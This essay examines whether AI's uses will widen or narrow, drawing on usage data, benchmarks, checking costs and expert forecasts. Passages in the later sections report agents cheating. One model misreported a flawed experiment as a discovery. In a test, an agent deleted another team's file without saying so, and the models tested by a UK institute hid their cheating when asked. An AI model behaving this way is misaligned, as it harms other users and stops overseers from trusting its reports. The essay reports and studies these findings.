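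People on Claude.ai were dividing their requests more evenly among known uses, but had discovered few new ones. Almost every task in the February sample had appeared in an earlier one. Part of the change came from some programmers moving to Claude Code, a separate coding tool that uses the API, which removed a very common task from the chatbot's total. Coursework also fell from 19 to 12 per cent of conversations, partly because of student holidays, and personal use rose from 35 to 42 per cent.

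The API figures are the best sign that businesses may be settling on a limited set of uses. Concentration seems to have risen mostly before November 2025, since it was roughly flat over the next three months. But Claude Code splits a programming job into many small requests, which Anthropic counts as different tasks, so the later figures may understate how much of the traffic is programming. However, a company's use also becomes more concentrated if it does ten times as much programming with AI and keeps its other uses unchanged.

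Scientists' use of AI clusters in a similar way. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis made up 33.7 per cent of the Claude sessions in a study of research use, and 48.1 per cent of the Claude Code sessions. Anthropic estimated that researchers spent only 27.6 per cent of their time on data analysis. The scientists surveyed rated coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results than analysing it.

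The latest edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, from June 2026, examines what people get from conversations with Claude's chatbot and its Cowork tool. Explanations were the most common result, at 17 per cent, followed by documents and reports at 15 per cent and guidance at 11 per cent (Anthropic, 2026). Code and other technical work made up about a sixth. The newest users brought tasks from lower-paid jobs than early adopters had, which suggests that Claude was spreading beyond programmers.

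### A falling share of work

Use of ChatGPT has shifted towards private life. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, reports that work fell from 51.6 to 32.2 per cent of requests on consumer accounts, based on OpenAI data from July 2024 to September 2026. The smaller share does not necessarily mean that businesses are losing interest, because the number of work requests still rises if total requests grow by more than about 60 per cent (51.6 ÷ 32.2 is about 1.6), and ChatGPT grew a great deal in that time.

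The mix of ChatGPT requests has changed too. Rijo (2026) reports in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* that practical advice is now the most common request, at 28.1 per cent. Help with coding fell to 4.6 per cent. Programmers probably haven't stopped using AI, because OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) leaves out company accounts and Codex, its coding tool, so a programmer who moves from ChatGPT to Codex is no longer counted.

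OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that users double the number of different things they have tried within six months of signing up. But OpenAI counts everything a person has ever tried, so the number cannot fall. If a user asks for one recipe in January and never asks for another, recipes still count in June. The number of messages people send each day rose by 50 per cent over the same six months. This is better evidence that they found ChatGPT useful, because that number could have fallen.

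People also use AI for work outside their own jobs. Chin and Richmond (2026), in *Work at the Frontier*, found that 16.8 per cent of work messages to ChatGPT concerned tasks that traditionally belonged to another occupation, such as a designer asking about marketing. Among messages tied to a particular occupation, the share was 43.5 per cent. Existing uses are therefore spreading to more people.

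OpenAI and Anthropic both profit from the impression that everyone uses AI for everything, and software classifies the usage data. Even so, the decline in work's share of ChatGPT requests doesn't make OpenAI's business look better, and the API figures don't suggest unlimited variety. Individuals are using AI for a wider mix of things, while businesses may be concentrating on a few. Neither company's data show that the number of uses is falling.

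### A technology that changes under its adopters

A bigger problem with the argument from the earlier cases is that AI models improve while companies are using them. A project that failed in 2024 may work in 2026 even if the company has learned nothing.

To fill in an online form, software has to look at a screen, click in the right places and type. *OSWorld* (Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 369 everyday computer tasks. The best model completed about 12 per cent, and people about 72 per cent. By late 2026 OpenAI listed online forms, customer records and calendars among the tedious jobs its GPT-6 Astra model handles. Astra scored 72.6 per cent on a newer version of the test, taking about 40 minutes per task. The two versions contain different tasks, so the scores are not directly comparable, but an office that gave up on automating its forms in 2024 would have good reason to try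 again.

Some of this improvement comes from better methods, not just larger computers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms became about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, if the computing to train a model costs $36 million today, the computing to train an equally good one in two years would cost $1 million.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have been the main source of progress in recent years. Kaplan says that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, and that outsiders had usually overestimated this number. Computing power is still very important because researchers need it to find better algorithms.

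Developers train a model in two stages. They first teach it to predict text, and measure its errors with a number called the *loss*. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks well. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, lists several OpenAI models with their losses and their scores on an index of overall ability:

| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Ability index |
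|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 were equally good at predicting text, but o1 was much more capable. GPT-4.5 predicted text best of the four models but still scored well below o3. Most of the difference came from the second stage of training. Developers can therefore make a model much more useful without improving its text prediction, which is one reason its uses can change quickly.

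Generative AI has continued to improve. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that models are quickly getting better at the skills AI research requires, and that this progress is becoming harder to measure.

Developers could also decide to slow down. Kaplan was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who proposed that AI companies agree on limits and not cross each one until they can better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan wants such limits to account for more than loss. If companies adopt them, businesses will wait longer for models that can do what today's can't.

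### Did the earlier technologies improve enough?

The cloud also improved while people were already using it. Hashimoto (2023) recalls in *Growth of AI Through a Cloud Lens* that Amazon launched its rented servers in 2006 without permanent storage or fixed network addresses, and added both in 2008. Private networks followed in 2009. Hashimoto, who co-founded HashiCorp, also remembers sceptics wrongly predicting that real businesses would never use the cloud, then that the largest companies wouldn't, then that governments wouldn't.

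Start-ups benefited from the early cloud because they could do without the features it lacked. But later improvements to the cloud did not solve every customer's problems. GEICO began moving in 2013, after Amazon had added these features, but its old applications needed a redesign that another decade of improvements to the cloud did not provide.

A good enough hosted database arrived too late to help the Guardian. Later versions of Kubernetes would have helped ThousandEyes, but not the Rockefeller archive. Improvements mainly helped adopters who really needed the technology and could manage until the improvements arrived.

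AI may help more of its early adopters than the earlier technologies did, because a better model can supply some of the skill a company lacks. A coding agent could do part of the redesign that GEICO put off and write the Kubernetes configuration that the archive's staff found finicky. But GEICO would still have to decide which of its 600 systems to keep, and the archive still wouldn't need a cluster.

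Rapid improvement is also a reason to wait. A company that spent 2024 working around its AI model's weaknesses, as Gitpod did with Kubernetes, may find that a 2026 model doesn't have them. The pace of progress counts against the prediction that AI's uses will narrow, but it also makes many early AI projects look more premature.

### Work that still isn't good enough

The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, such as designing charts and planning research, and grades the results as it would grade an employee's. In October 2026 the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) calls this "still a failed task", because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

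In a small experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important discovery about the models, and someone who read only the conclusion might have believed it.

A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six newer or competing models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two were about equal on Epoch's index of standard tests. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

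These scores can rise a long way before a company can hand over any work, and then it may be able to hand over several tasks at about the same time. Epoch had already removed the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. A test that drops tasks once models can do them will keep making AI look incapable, so its results are better evidence about the remaining tasks than about AI's overall usefulness.

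The remaining problems mostly involve judgement, and experienced workers notice this too. In Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 Claude users, those with at least 15 years of experience put the share of their work that AI could do about 10 percentage points lower than beginners did. Respondents most often named judgement and an understanding of the situation as things AI would never be able to do. People are poor at predicting what a new technology will never do, as Hashimoto's cloud sceptics were, but they may be right about what AI can't do now.

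### The cost of checking

AI can save time even when it is often wrong, if its mistakes are easy to find. Suppose a person needs 60 minutes to write a report. AI drafts one in seconds, and the person spends 15 minutes checking it, then writes the report from scratch if the draft is unacceptable. On average, the job takes 15 minutes plus 60 minutes times the share of drafts rejected, so AI saves time if more than a quarter of its drafts are acceptable. If checking takes 50 minutes, more than five in six must be acceptable.

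AI generally saves time only if its success rate exceeds the checking time divided by the time the job would take without AI. This favours programs that can be tested automatically over legal advice that a lawyer has to reread line by line. If AI does settle into a limited set of uses, which ones last may depend as much on how easily people can check the work as on how well AI does it.

Anthropic has run into a limit on how much AI output its employees can read. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August the company's AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, and if that output doubled, reading it would take the whole week. Employees had started building tools to monitor the agents instead of reading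 everything themselves.

Checking gets harder when an agent hides its shortcuts. The start-up Gray Swan gives agents tasks and records how often they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

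GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8 per cent of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8 per cent. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1 per cent of runs and Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon has a rate of 8.0 per cent on Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

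These large differences suggest that developers can greatly reduce cheating, so it may not be a permanent limit. But even a low rate can cause trouble. If an agent cheats on four of 100 jobs, a manager who checks ten at random will miss all four about 65 per cent of the time. The scenarios presumably offer more chances to cheat than ordinary work does, so real rates may be lower. Gray Swan works in AI security, so it benefits when companies worry about this problem.

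Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that a British government institute found a similar problem when it tested five models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. A company therefore can't rely on asking an agent what it did and needs independent records.

### Choosing, leaving and paying

Chatbots are much easier to leave than databases. Jozefiak (2026), in *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex*, describes returning to an OpenAI product within about a week of a new model's release.

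People can easily stop using generative AI, so they have probably already dropped many uses that didn't help them. Hadoop customers had clusters to maintain and staff who knew how to run them, so they could keep using the technology long after it stopped making sense, which allowed mistakes to build up. Today's uses of chatbots have lasted even though quitting is easier, which makes a sudden collapse less likely.

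Switching models is becoming harder as companies connect agents to their own records and build their routines around them. Jozefiak's main agent still ran on Anthropic's models. A company with a hundred such agents might have to retest all of them before switching. Switching models does not reduce the use of AI, even if it ruins a supplier.

AI also does work, whereas the four earlier technologies mostly gave other programs somewhere to run or keep their data. In an earlier study, Anthropic found that 77 per cent of business use through its API involved handing Claude a task to complete, compared with about half of the use on Claude.ai. In its June index, Anthropic reported that people who wrote a blog post with the chatbot typically exchanged 13 rounds of messages, while a typical Claude Code session that produced one contained a single instruction.

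Generative AI has many more possible uses than Kubernetes, because the number depends on how much work people do rather than how many machines a company runs. Its mistakes also matter more. A company is responsible if its AI agent sends the wrong letter to 5,000 customers, whereas a program may just run slowly if Kubernetes puts a container on the wrong machine.

The effect of prices is harder to assess. If AI companies charge less than their services cost, some of today's uses depend on a subsidy. Suppose the price of a request rises from 1 cent to 3 cents. Someone who gets 2 cents of value from each request will stop, while a lawyer who saves $20 will continue. Higher prices would therefore remove casual uses first, and those now make up most of the requests on consumer ChatGPT. Advertising could pay for some of them, as Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) suggests.

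For now, prices for a given level of ability seem to be falling. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens it reads and $40 per million it writes, considerably less than Fable 5.1. A low price doesn't prove that Anthropic's costs are low, though. Customers can download open models from companies such as Nvidia and Moonshot and run them on rented servers, which limits how far anyone can raise prices. Those models did badly on Gray Swan's test, so a customer who chooses one to save money may have to spend more on checking.

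### What people expect

The Rutgers lecturer who lists "AI for everything" as the latest wave of hype complains that people adopt AI as if it removed the need for correct data, clear requirements and someone to take responsibility. He does not think AI is useless. Epoch's results and the Commonwealth Bank case support him. They are reasons to expect fewer uses than the promoters promised, but not necessarily fewer than today.

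In 2023, Werdmuller predicted that AI would crash within a few years, that some companies would fail, and that AI would then become a "mainstream, but not dominant" technology. He asked readers to "call me on it" if AI kept growing exponentially and never reached a trough of disillusionment.

Gartner placed generative AI in the trough in 2025, but organisations kept increasing their use of it and their spending on it. Mowshowitz reports that Fable 5.2 has solved two open problems in theoretical physics, which makes it hard to defend Werdmuller's description of AI as an advanced form of auto-complete. Werdmuller could still be right about a crash, but use could keep growing after one, as it did with railways and the internet.

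Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take a different view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and write that calling it normal "is not to understate its impact". They expect change to take decades because organisations have to learn to use AI safely and reorganise themselves around it. They also expect controlling AI to become a growing share of people's work, which is close to what happened at Anthropic. If they are right, AI's uses will increase slowly, and companies that expect quick results will often be disappointed.

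Hashimoto compares AI with the cloud and reaches the opposite conclusion from the sceptics. He argued in 2023 that AI might be the start of a "platform shift", a change in how people build and deliver nearly all software, and that it was in the "extremely early innings of a very long game". Like the early cloud, AI was immediately useful for small projects, and companies could add it to software they already had. Whether someone expects AI's uses to grow or shrink therefore depends heavily on whether they compare it with the cloud or with Hadoop.

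Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who co-founded Google DeepMind, expect AI to advance beyond the point where these comparisons apply. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Hassabis expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) in two to three years. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human mental abilities. One test he proposes is whether a model that has learned only what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

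Legg uses a lower standard, which he calls "Minimal AGI". According to Digg, in November 2026 he put the chance of reaching it before 2028 at more than 50 per cent, and provisionally estimated it at 65 per cent. Both men work for a company that sells AI, but they know much about unreleased models, and their forecasts will be easy to check fairly soon.

If they are right, AI's lack of ability will no longer do much to limit what people use it for, but other limits could remain. For example, a hospital might still want a doctor to approve each treatment, and a small business might not want to pay for the best model to do its filing.
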